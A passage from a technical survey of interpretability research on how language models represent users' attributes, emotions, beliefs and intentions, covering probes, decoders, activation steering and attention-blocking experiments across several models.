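A decoder could predict the model's answers from something that accompanies the assumption but doesn't help produce those answers. Choi and colleagues tested this by using the decoder to edit activations. In one kind of edit, the user's self-description suggested Switzerland, and they adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to answer "Lebanon". They kept both models' weights fixed. They then put the edited activations back into the subject model and checked whether its answers now suited a Lebanese user.

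With a decoder that reads the residual stream at every layer, the edits moved the model's answers to the target gender and, for most pairs of values, to the target country, occupation or religion. The decoder's readings matched the model's changing answers closely for gender and less closely for country.

A decoder limited to layer 15 read attributes about as well as the all-layer decoder, but was much worse for steering. Steering with it changed the decoder's own answer to the target but changed the subject model's answers far less.

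Choi and colleagues don't test why the decoder reads well but steers badly. One possible reason is that an edit at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and attention still draws on the user's message in those layers as the model writes its reply. But another decoder in the study read from every layer, using the keys and values (the vectors that attention uses to match positions and copy information between them). It also read well and steered badly, so covering every layer isn't enough to steer well.

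Another possible reason is that the 20 steps find changes that alter the decoder's output without affecting what the model uses, much as small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A further experiment by Choi and colleagues fits this explanation. They traced which neurons most influenced the model's assumption about the user's country, and picked 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They pushed each group towards extreme values while the model processed the user's message. The model's answers shifted to the corresponding country, and the single-layer decoder followed the shift as well as the all-layer one did.

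The single-layer decoder therefore responds to changes that affect the model's answers, as long as those changes aren't made through the decoder itself. Although successful steering through a decoder is good evidence for its readings, poor steering is only weak evidence against them.

### Compressing the assumption into 128 numbers

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders to read, then tested whether they could also steer the model. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues trained for both at once, using two copies of the same model and leaving the weights of both unchanged.

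1. The first copy, the teacher, processes a real conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activation h at the last token, in one chosen layer, into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
2. The second copy, the student, receives a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their income level, but never receives the conversation.
3. A second learned matrix B turns the user vector into an addition to the student's own activation, h′ = h + Bv.
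4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those that the model gives when it has both the conversation and the question.

With b(a) for the probability that the model gives to option a when it has the conversation, and b̂(a) for the student's probability, training minimises the average of

loss = Σ b(a) · log( b(a) / b̂(a) )

which sums over the options and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student has no other source of information about the conversation, so whatever it needs to match the model's answers must be in the 128 numbers. Nobody has to label the users, because the model's own answers supply the targets.

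Holmov and colleagues did this for 13 attributes, using about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts. Linear probes on the 128-number user vector predicted the model's assumptions almost as well as probes on the full activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, macro F1 was 0.67 for the user vector, 0.70 for the full activation, and 0.32 for random vectors.

To steer from "man" to "woman", they added the difference between the average user vectors for the two groups, as classified by the model, to the model's activations through B. They then measured how often this flipped the model's multiple-choice answers about the user. For comparison, they steered with the difference between the full activations and with a random direction, using the best strength they found for each method.

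| Model | Flipped with the user vector | Flipped with the full activation | Flipped with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison favours the user vector, because training fitted B to change the answers to this kind of question. Replacing B with a random matrix of the same shape made steering worse for 85 of 86 pairs of values on Llama, so the effect depends heavily on where the vector enters the model. Steering one attribute on Llama also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Beyond multiple-choice questions, Holmov and colleagues give individual examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender.

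Much of the user vector is the same for everyone. In all three models, decoding the average vector gives a middle-income man from Europe, though with low confidence. Llama classified 94% of users as university-educated. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped this default. A readout could match such an assumption almost perfectly and still reveal very little about any particular user.

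### Stated attributes and ordinary conversation

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on stated attributes can find what the model assumes when users state nothing. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an ordinary task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. They trained one set of probes on 15,000 of these messages and another on the model's assumptions in natural conversations, then tested each set on both kinds of text. The scores are macro F1, and guessing would give about 0.34.

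| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on statements | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Probes trained on stated user attributes are a poor way to find out what a model assumes about users in ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a stated attribute differently from one it infers.

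A simpler explanation for the failure is that the probe learned to recognise particular sentences. Each value of an attribute had only four fixed wordings, which appeared in both the training and test messages but never in the natural conversations. Recognising them would be enough to score 0.99. The score achievable from the words alone is probably close to 1 here, as *How High Is 0.6?* found for role-played users.

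The probes trained on natural conversations give better evidence about the representations. They scored 0.58 to 0.72 on statements absent from their training data, so the activations for stated and inferred attributes must have something in common.

### Is there a single belief to read?

All of this assumes that the model has one belief about the user's gender or income for a readout to match. Perhaps it has only separate tendencies for different tasks, and treats the same user as a woman when writing a story and as a man when recommending a salary. The story request that nearly always produced a woman is consistent with this. So are the results of Holmov and colleagues, who found that rewording a question or rearranging its options often changed the answer. On average, only 72% to 78% of a question's versions produced the majority answer. Choi and colleagues accept that a "true" internal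 representation may not be well defined, and aim only to predict what the model does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly tested whether a single belief underlies a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, though not for beliefs about users. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The questions included whether a patient has chronic kidney disease and whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others asking the model to make a decision or accept a bet that depended on the answer.

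They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds(yes) = α + β · log-odds(z), with β > 0

where log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β belong to the prompt, while z belongs to the case. A model may need to be nearly certain before it votes to eliminate a player, but only fairly confident before it accepts a bet with good odds. Its answers can therefore look contradictory and still come from the same z.

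Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a random pair of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. In the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability was enough to achieve over 90% of the predictive performance. The weaker models were much less predictable. Most of the user experiments described above involved models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for which the assumption of a single belief is least safe.

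A model's guess about the user may also depend on how it happens to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which passage preceded them. If beliefs about users vary in the same way, a probe that reads the user's message before any reasoning starts can at best predict the usual outcome, because the same message can lead to different conclusions.

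Answers can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the model's guess about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions on topics such as salaries, benefits and medical care to real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups of users, the most distinct groups were only $360 apart on average, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's attributes did. If men in a dataset discuss job searches more often and women discuss travel more often, a model could recommend different salaries to them without representing anyone's gender.

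Similarly, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes for whether a statement is true may track how coherent or likely the statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

An information box names the gender, which avoids the confusion with topic, but it may also prompt a guess the model wouldn't otherwise have made. A salary question is less leading but harder to interpret. Researchers could use both kinds of question and compare conversations on the same topic by users with different attributes. If a readout predicted both the named gender and the remaining salary differences, it would more plausibly reflect a belief about the user than the topic or the wording of one question.

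## What can be read about a user's feelings, knowledge and intentions?

Unlike their age, a user's mood, beliefs and aims can change from one message to the next. For example, a user might feel great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a life-threatening dose, and ask for help getting more. This user is cheerful, apparently doesn't know about the danger, and hasn't explained what the extra tablets are for.

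Readings of a user's feelings, knowledge or intentions are harder to check than readings of age or gender, because people rarely record what they felt or believed when they wrote each message. Researchers mostly use substitutes for these records, such as the emotion they told a writer to depict or the belief a character would hold given a story's plot.

### How emotion vectors are built

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They then recorded its activations on these stories and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

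v(e) = average activation over stories about e − average activation over all stories

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. To remove other influences, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that account for half of the variation there, and took those directions out of every emotion vector. They didn't train a classifier. To read an activation h, they measured how closely it points in the same direction as the vector:

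cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning, and the matching vectors generally responded strongly. When they changed only the dose in the Tylenol message, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, even when measured on the user's own words.

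But the user in that message feels great. The "terrified" reading reflects the danger of the situation, so an emotion vector active on a user's message doesn't necessarily show what the user feels. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference* (2025) suggests how situations and emotions may be connected. It draws on a psychological theory that people infer emotions from appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, and its probes could read appraisals from activations too.

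### Telling the user's emotion from the assistant's

A message about a dead dog calls for a sad or gentle reply, so a "sad" reading could reflect the user's emotion or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the tone of a suitable reply. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. The researchers took readings at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

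The two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" vector became much more active at the colon for all eight messages, whatever the user had expressed. Readings at the colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message (0.87 against 0.59). This suggests that in Claude, a reading at the colon mostly reflects the coming reply.

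This varies between models. An informal replication with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B produced mostly similar results, but the correlation between the user's emotion and the reading at the assistant's position was 0.63. The two positions share about 40% of their variation in Llama and 1% in Claude (the squared correlations). Llama may prepare replies that mirror the user's mood more than Claude's do.

Some of Llama's correlation could also come from the vectors themselves. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors for Gemma 2 27B, a model without chatbot training, and used them to read the emotion at the last token of each of the twelve messages. The highest-scoring emotion was wrong for all twelve, because some vectors scored higher than others regardless of the message. Subtracting each vector's average score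 put the right emotion in the top 15 for all twelve, but Hollowell added this correction only after the first test failed, and treats the result as suggestive. If some of Llama's vectors also score higher regardless of the message, that alone would make readings at any two positions correlate.

Mirroring may also depend on the emotion. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared users' opening messages with replies from the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, using 20 messages for each of ten emotions. Replies to grateful users were slightly closer to the direction for gratitude than the users' messages were, while replies to furious users were much further from the direction for fury than those users' messages were.

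Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, both on that speaker's own turns and on the other's. The vector for the human's anger on the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. Both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking. Relabeling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference.

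Claude therefore seems to use one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, with none reserved for users. A researcher who wants to track the user's emotions during the assistant's reply would need the second set. But those directions also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they don't reflect the user's emotions alone.

The emotion vectors are also local, reflecting whatever emotion matters for the next few words. If a user mentions a bereavement and then asks about parking, the vectors might show no grief at the parking question. Attention can still retrieve the earlier emotion when it becomes relevant. In a text describing a calm person and an upset one, for example, the "calm" vector became active again at a later "her" that referred to the calm person.

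Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on generated dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and between 39% and 83% in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

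### How much the words give away

The ground truth for Claude's emotion vectors is the emotion named in the instruction for each story. Sofroniew and colleagues checked 300 of the stories by hand. They didn't run a text-only baseline, but they expect a simple text-embedding model would arrange the emotions in much the same way.

Hollowell tested something close to this by using only Gemma's token embeddings. The test compared the model's emotion vectors with people's ratings of emotion words for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The correlation with valence ratings was already 0.48 in the embeddings and reached 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The correlation with arousal ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.67, but this result held only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. Much of the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant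 emotions is therefore already in the token embeddings, while the layers add most of the information about intensity. These correlations measure how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, and are weak evidence of how accurately the vectors would read a person's emotions.

Hollowell also searched 47,274 documents for the tokens on which each vector was most active. For 53% of the vectors, the top token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. The passages around the vectors' top tokens were generally emotional, so the vectors can be used to find an emotional passage, but not the word that conveys the emotion.

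Bollepally and colleagues did run a text-only baseline. They used short descriptions of experiences from EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection in which each description has an emotion label. With ten emotions, a linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the label 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only weighted word counts. On 800 test descriptions, a gap of nine points is unlikely to be chance. With a ceiling of 1, Garg's U is

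U = (0.636 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) ≈ 0.20

The highest achievable accuracy must be lower, because the labels overlap. The description "Passing of my mother" has the label "devastated", so a probe that answered "sad" would be marked wrong. The probe may therefore recover more than a fifth of what the word counts miss.

Removing the emotion words from a story leaves other clues that a probe could use. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides emotional stories without emotion keywords, each paired with a neutral version. VADER, a standard tool that scores sentiment from a word list, still gave the two groups significantly different scores, because words for emotional situations differ from words for neutral ones. The stories about admiration are also more engaging than their neutral versions, so a probe could be detecting interest instead of admiration.

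Other labels come from people who read the text. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues used such labels to build directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). An activation's scores on the eight directions were enough to classify tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. The researchers compared these scores with random directions and with the full activation, but not with a text-only classifier. They conclude that their results don't establish a mechanism specific to emotion.

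*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's activations predict writers' own reports of their feelings. It used 10,090 short essays by 120 American service workers, who wrote about how they were feeling up to three times a day, for two weeks at a time, and rated their own valence and arousal. For single essays, a linear model on RoBERTa's activations predicted the writer's valence with a correlation of 0.63 and arousal with 0.36. For a person's average over two weeks, the correlation was 0.75 for valence but only 0.33 for arousal.

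A person's momentary mood is harder to read than their usual mood, although averaging ratings to measure the usual mood also removes some of the noise. Soni and colleagues compared different kinds of activations but ran no text-only baseline. The essays were about the writers' feelings, so a baseline that counts words might do well on them.

### What a speaker believes and what is true

Psychologists use stories like this one to test whether children can separate someone's belief from the facts. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who expects Maxi to look in the blue cupboard has kept track of a belief that the child knows is false.

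*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) is an early attempt to find the same separation in activations. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave false-belief stories to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and trained linear probes on individual attention heads. One kind of probe predicts what the character believes, and the other what is true in the story. For Maxi, the labels would be:

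| Was Maxi there for the move? | Claim | True according to Maxi | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The chocolate is in the green cupboard | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The chocolate is in the blue cupboard | No | No |
| No | The chocolate is in the green cupboard | No | Yes |
| No | The chocolate is in the blue cupboard | Yes | No |

Without the stories in which Maxi is out, the last two columns would be identical, and we couldn't tell a probe for his belief from a probe for the facts. The probes could decode the two separately. Steering along the probes' directions also changed the models' answers, including on other belief tasks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used the same two kinds of label with models that also process images and video, and found many attention heads from which a probe could accurately read the character's belief.

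The plot determines what Maxi believes, so the correct label is known. The account in *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions no text-only baseline, but a balanced design would keep such a baseline's accuracy low. If all four rows are equally common, neither the colour in the claim nor Maxi's absence predicts his belief on its own. A linear classifier that counts single words would then be at chance, as it was for Ana and Ben's shared accounts.

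A more flexible classifier could still learn a shortcut, such as "if the character was out, choose the old place", and language models may do so too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In a 2023 variant by Ullman, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original but often failed the variant. Researchers should test belief probes the same way, because a probe that still detects a false belief when the bag is transparent is only detecting the type of story.

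Even a probe that passes may be detecting something broader than belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with false photographs in Qwen2.5-14B. A photograph of the blue cupboard taken before the chocolate was moved still shows the chocolate inside, so it is wrong about the present in the same way as a false belief, but no mind is involved. For both beliefs and photographs, a group of attention heads tracks whether the representation differs from the current state of the world. Other heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The paper leaves open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

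Maxi's belief is also easier for a model to work out than a user's. The narrator states where the chocolate is, but the Tylenol user's message doesn't say that the dose is dangerous. The model has to know that from its training and infer from the cheerful tone that the user doesn't. These story experiments don't test that case, though an attention-masking study in the next section deals with users' own beliefs. The closest evidence so far on expertise, such as whether a user has medical training, is Chen and colleagues' education probe, which did no better than word counts.

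### Intentions, and why one direction may not be enough

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each divided into subcategories. It finds that activations represent these personas in low-dimensional subspaces rather than along a single "user" direction.

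Suppose a locksmith, a burglar and a novelist each ask how to open a lock. If the model represented intent along a single direction, each user would get one number. Unless two of the numbers were equal, one user would have to fall between the other two, as if a novelist were halfway from locksmith to burglar. With two directions, the three can be equally far apart, at the corners of a triangle:

locksmith (1, 0), burglar (−0.5, 0.87), novelist (−0.5, −0.87)

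A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives the burglar and the novelist the same score, −0.5. The second coordinate separates them. These two directions span a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace of an activation space with thousands of dimensions. In general, a k-dimensional subspace has k perpendicular directions u₁, …, uₖ of length 1, and a user's position in it is

(u₁·h, u₂·h, …, uₖ·h)

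Linear probes still work in this case because a probe with separate weights for each kind of intent can use all the coordinates. But a single scale from harmless to malicious would miss some of the differences between kinds of intent.

Low dimensionality can also be a product of the method. Khan and colleagues computed each of their eight emotion directions by subtracting the average of the other seven emotions. The eight directions therefore add up to zero and span at most seven dimensions, regardless of the model. A persona subspace built from the averages of a few subcategories will likewise have few dimensions. The ICML paper also reports that changing activations along directions within the subspaces shifted the model's inferred profile of the user, which is more informative than the subspaces' low dimensionality. The intent a model infers from a user can also affect whether it refuses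 a request.

Intent is the hardest of these states to verify because users can lie about it. A burglar, for example, can claim to be a locksmith. Researchers can assign an intent to an invented user, but then the label describes what they told the writer to convey. The ICML paper's abstract gives neither the source of its labels nor a text-only baseline. Such a baseline could score high, as it did for harmful requests in *False Sense of Security*. A probe for intent would have more room to improve on the baseline if the locksmith and the burglar asked for help in the same words and only their earlier messages hinted at the difference.

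## Where in the network, and when in a conversation, does the information appear?

Most of the probes described so far read the activation at a message's last token, so if a user writes "as a dad of three" at the start, attention has to move that information to the end before a probe can read it. The informal replication of August 2026, which tested how single edits such as an added emoji change a probe's reading, also traced this movement through the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

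An experimenter can run two messages that are identical except for an emoji, then copy one message's activations into the other at the tokens they share, one layer at a time, and measure how much of the difference between the two probe readings remains. In an early layer, most of it remains, because the information is still at the emoji's tokens. In a late layer, copying removes the difference, because the last token, which the messages share, now holds the information.

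The median crossing was around layer 16 for explicit disclosures and emojis. For expanded contractions ("I am" for "I'm"), it was around layer 6, but these edits barely changed any reading, so there was little difference to trace. The experiment used only the ten pairs with the largest shifts for each kind of edit, and smaller shifts may travel differently. Still, a probe at the last token in layer 10 would probably miss much of what an emoji contributes, even though the emoji's own vector differs from the start.

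### A running summary or a look back

In a long conversation, the words that reveal something about the user may be thousands of tokens before the latest one. The model could copy a running summary of the user forward from turn to turn, so that the information is available in recent text. Or it could leave the information where it first appeared and retrieve it from there when needed.

Keeping a running summary of the user and looking back at earlier messages both rely on attention, but they differ in where the last token gets the information. Suppose a user says she is pregnant in her first message, discusses furniture for eight more, then asks about wine. If the model keeps a running summary, its activations on the furniture tokens already encode the pregnancy. If it looks back instead, it attends to the word "pregnant" itself when it processes the question about wine.

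Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the second pattern in Llama-3-70B when it answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, two characters each fill a container, one with beer and the other with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. In their account, the model marks each drink's token with its place in the order of events. When asked the question, it builds a matching marker at the last token, and attention uses the match to retrieve the drink's name.

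They tested this by patching in the last token's activation from a second story, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. The correct answers were "coffee", the second drink in the original story, and "tea", the first drink in the other. When they patched any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activation evidently meant something like "the first drink", and the model looked that up in the original text. After layer 56, patching produced "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word from the second story.

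Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model would learn to label information and leave it in place because it processes a text before it receives any questions about it, and this avoids preparing answers to every possible question. That argument fits facts like a user's pregnancy or peanut allergy better than attributes that could affect almost every reply, such as the user's age, for which a running summary might be worth keeping.

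### Blocking the view of the revealing words

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) tested the two hypotheses in conversations. It used 121 factual claims, many of them about popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In 1,452 conversations, GPT-5-mini played a user who believed a claim, rejected it or was unsure. The first message conveyed the user's belief, ideally without stating it outright. Three to six turns on unrelated topics followed, and then a neutral question.

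Kamdar ran these through a compressed version of Qwen3-8B and trained linear probes to predict the user's belief and whether the claim was true. None of the test claims appeared in the training data.

| Where the probe reads | User's belief | Word counts for belief | Truth of the claim | Word counts for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first message | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| End of the last message | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
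| End of the last message, with attention to the revealing words blocked | 38–40% | | above 80% | |

For the last row, Kamdar prevented the last token from attending to the revealing words in any layer, and retrained the probes in case the information had changed form. Accuracy on the user's belief fell almost to chance, which is 33% for three equally common answers. The probe for truth was unaffected, so the block hadn't damaged the activations in general. Truth is easier to probe for, though, because a model can assess a claim from its training without any information about what the user thinks.

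Only the last token was blocked from attending to the first message. The tokens in between could still attend to it, and the last token could attend to them. If they had carried a running summary that a linear probe could read, accuracy should have stayed well above 40%. This suggests that the last token gets the information directly from the first message, at least for this kind of belief.

The gap between 81.7% and 57.9% doesn't establish that the model inferred anything beyond the user's wording. The first message is still part of the conversation, and word counts from that message alone score 86.4%, so a word-count classifier that gave that message enough weight would probably have matched or beaten the probe. The comparison does show that the information still reached the last token after several turns about something else.

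Kamdar also tried to steer the model by adding the difference between "believes it" and "rejects it" activations at layer 21, but this had no reliable effect. The differences for separate claims had cosines of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with each other. A probe can still work on new claims if these differences share a component. For example, if one shared component gives every pair a cosine of 0.15, each difference has a cosine of √0.15, or about 0.39, with that component.

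The experiment used one small model, one user simulator and a test set of about 36 claims. Kamdar acknowledges that the block removes many routes at once and doesn't rule out a lasting state. A user's opinion about knuckles also matters only when the subject comes up again, so keeping it available the rest of the time would be of little use. Repeating the test with age or gender would reveal more about user models, but it would need conversations in which only the first message contains any cue.

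### An outline with the details left behind

A larger study suggests that models do some of both. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models on conversations in which people book hotels, restaurants and other services. They probed the last token before the model acts on the user's request. The probes identified the kind of service (F1 of 0.93 to 0.98) more accurately than the details the user had specified (0.75 to 0.81).

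The details themselves were mostly missing from the last token. When users had given a value three turns earlier, a probe identified it 96% to 99% of the time from the words that stated it, but only 18% to 31% of the time from the last token. When Dokme and Heck appended the name of the detail, accuracy at that name rose to between 62% and 94%. The model seems to retrieve the value when it is about to produce it.

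Similarly, blocking attention to the original words reduced the models' accuracy at producing the correct value, from 47–61% to 20–24%, but hardly changed the probes' readings of which details the user had specified.

A probe can also read information that was copied to later tokens even when the model doesn't use that copy to answer a question. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B a user's descriptions of eight story characters, one after another. A probe could read each character's trait from the tokens about the next character, where the model stores it in a different direction than on the character's own tokens. For most characters, the probe's accuracy dropped on the tokens after that. Bogdan and Lindsey then patched the model's activations on much shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Changing Alice's trait on her own tokens changed the model's answer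 to whether anyone was tall, but changing the copy on Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The copies did help the model work out who came after Alice.

Bogdan and Lindsey also looked for a dedicated summary of the user. In some conversations, the user included a self-description, beginning "Me:", among the descriptions of characters. Probes could decode it from the same directions and positions as the other descriptions. This is only weak evidence against a dedicated summary, because the setting was a game about hypothetical characters and gave the model no reason to treat the user's description as more important.

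### When the user changes

A parent may take over a child's chat, or users may correct something they said earlier. The vector at the original words can't change, because attention only moves information forward through the text. The model has to compute at a later position which information is current.

Another informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B changed the user's age partway through a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations with five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another, with four conversations for each of the 12 possible switches. In some, the user announced the change, as when a child goes to bed and his mother takes over. In others, the change came without warning, as when a request for an office memo followed a question about a teddy bear. After each turn, a probe in layer 20 estimated the user's age.

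When the user announced a switch to a new age group, the probe's reading changed almost immediately. Without an announcement, the change took up to about two turns on average, depending on the new group. But the count ended when the reading first matched the new group, so a reading that then changed back would still have counted as a success. Switches to adolescent were the fastest, perhaps partly because the probe outputs "adolescent" when the evidence is mixed. In one switch from child to adult, the reading changed to "adolescent" before it reached "adult".

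The new messages also contained many cues to the new age, so a probe that responded only to the latest message would have passed this test. A harder test would follow the handover with a question that someone of any age might ask, such as how to boil an egg. The probe would then have to rely on who had spoken last.

Dokme and Heck's results suggest that a probe at the last token could fail to identify the current value of a detail the user has changed. After the change, probes could still read the old value from the words that had stated it (87% to 90%) and the new value from its own words (89% to 94%). But at the last token, a probe choosing which of the two was current was right only 48% to 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the larger models often chose correctly even when the probe didn't, so a probe's failure doesn't mean that the model can't identify the current value.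 Four turns after the change, four of the eight models still depended more on the original mention than on the correction, and the other four showed no clear difference.

### When a direction changes its meaning

Everything so far assumes that a direction in activation space means the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They took yes-or-no questions with both possible answers filled in, and trained a linear classifier to separate the true answers from the false ones. They then placed the same kind of question at different points in a conversation and computed

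margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability, and the sum runs over the questions q. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the classifier, on average, scores wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a few examples, was enough to make the margin negative. The classifier might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training data. The margin still reversed for questions about consciousness in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and it also reversed in a conversation where the model claims spiritual powers. On general science questions, it stayed roughly the same. When two copies of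 a model argued for and against being conscious, the readings alternated with the speaker.

Science-fiction stories had much less effect than these conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. They used only a few conversations, several of them extreme, and none of their probes concerned the user. But role-play is common in chats, and when a forty-year-old plays a schoolboy, a probe for the user's age might detect the character's age instead.

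There are less dramatic ways for a probe trained on short prompts to misread a long conversation. Suppose activations late in conversations differ from those on short prompts by an average amount δ. The probe's score becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

so every user's score moves by the same w·δ, whoever they are. A score of 1, which is a probability of 73%, becomes −1 if w·δ is −2, and the probability drops to 27%. A shift like this could explain why Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes, trained on one-line introductions, tended to report a child at the end of long neutral conversations.

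The shift can also depend on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activations along a direction related to the model's own persona. They often drifted in conversations about therapy and philosophy but generally stayed stable in those about coding. An age probe whose weights overlap with that direction would score people seeking emotional support differently from programmers of the same age.

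The direction that separates two groups may also change. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single prompts to detect whether a question lacked information needed to answer it. They then applied the probes to 423 conversations in which the user supplied the necessary facts one message at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55, often below the 0.5 expected from guessing. For every model, the probe classified the question as answerable too early in at least 74% of conversations.

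In the conversations, the direction separating complete from incomplete requests was 57° to 81° away from every direction found with single prompts (cosines of about 0.55 to 0.15), so the single-prompt directions missed most of the difference between the two kinds of turn. Probes trained on the conversations themselves had an AUROC of about 0.93, but a word-count classifier reached 0.91, which left little room to show that the model's activations added anything.

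Training probes on long conversations is an obvious remedy but can be expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short texts had a test error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% achieved with long-conversation training. Another probe in the paper averages scores over a moving window and keeps the highest average. This works for something that needs to be detected only once, but if a mother took over a conversation from her child, a probe for the user's age could keep reporting a child long afterward.

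### Predicting where to probe

A 40-layer model processing 1,000 tokens has 40,000 places to put a probe, and trying them all requires labels for each. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find promising places without labels. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce.

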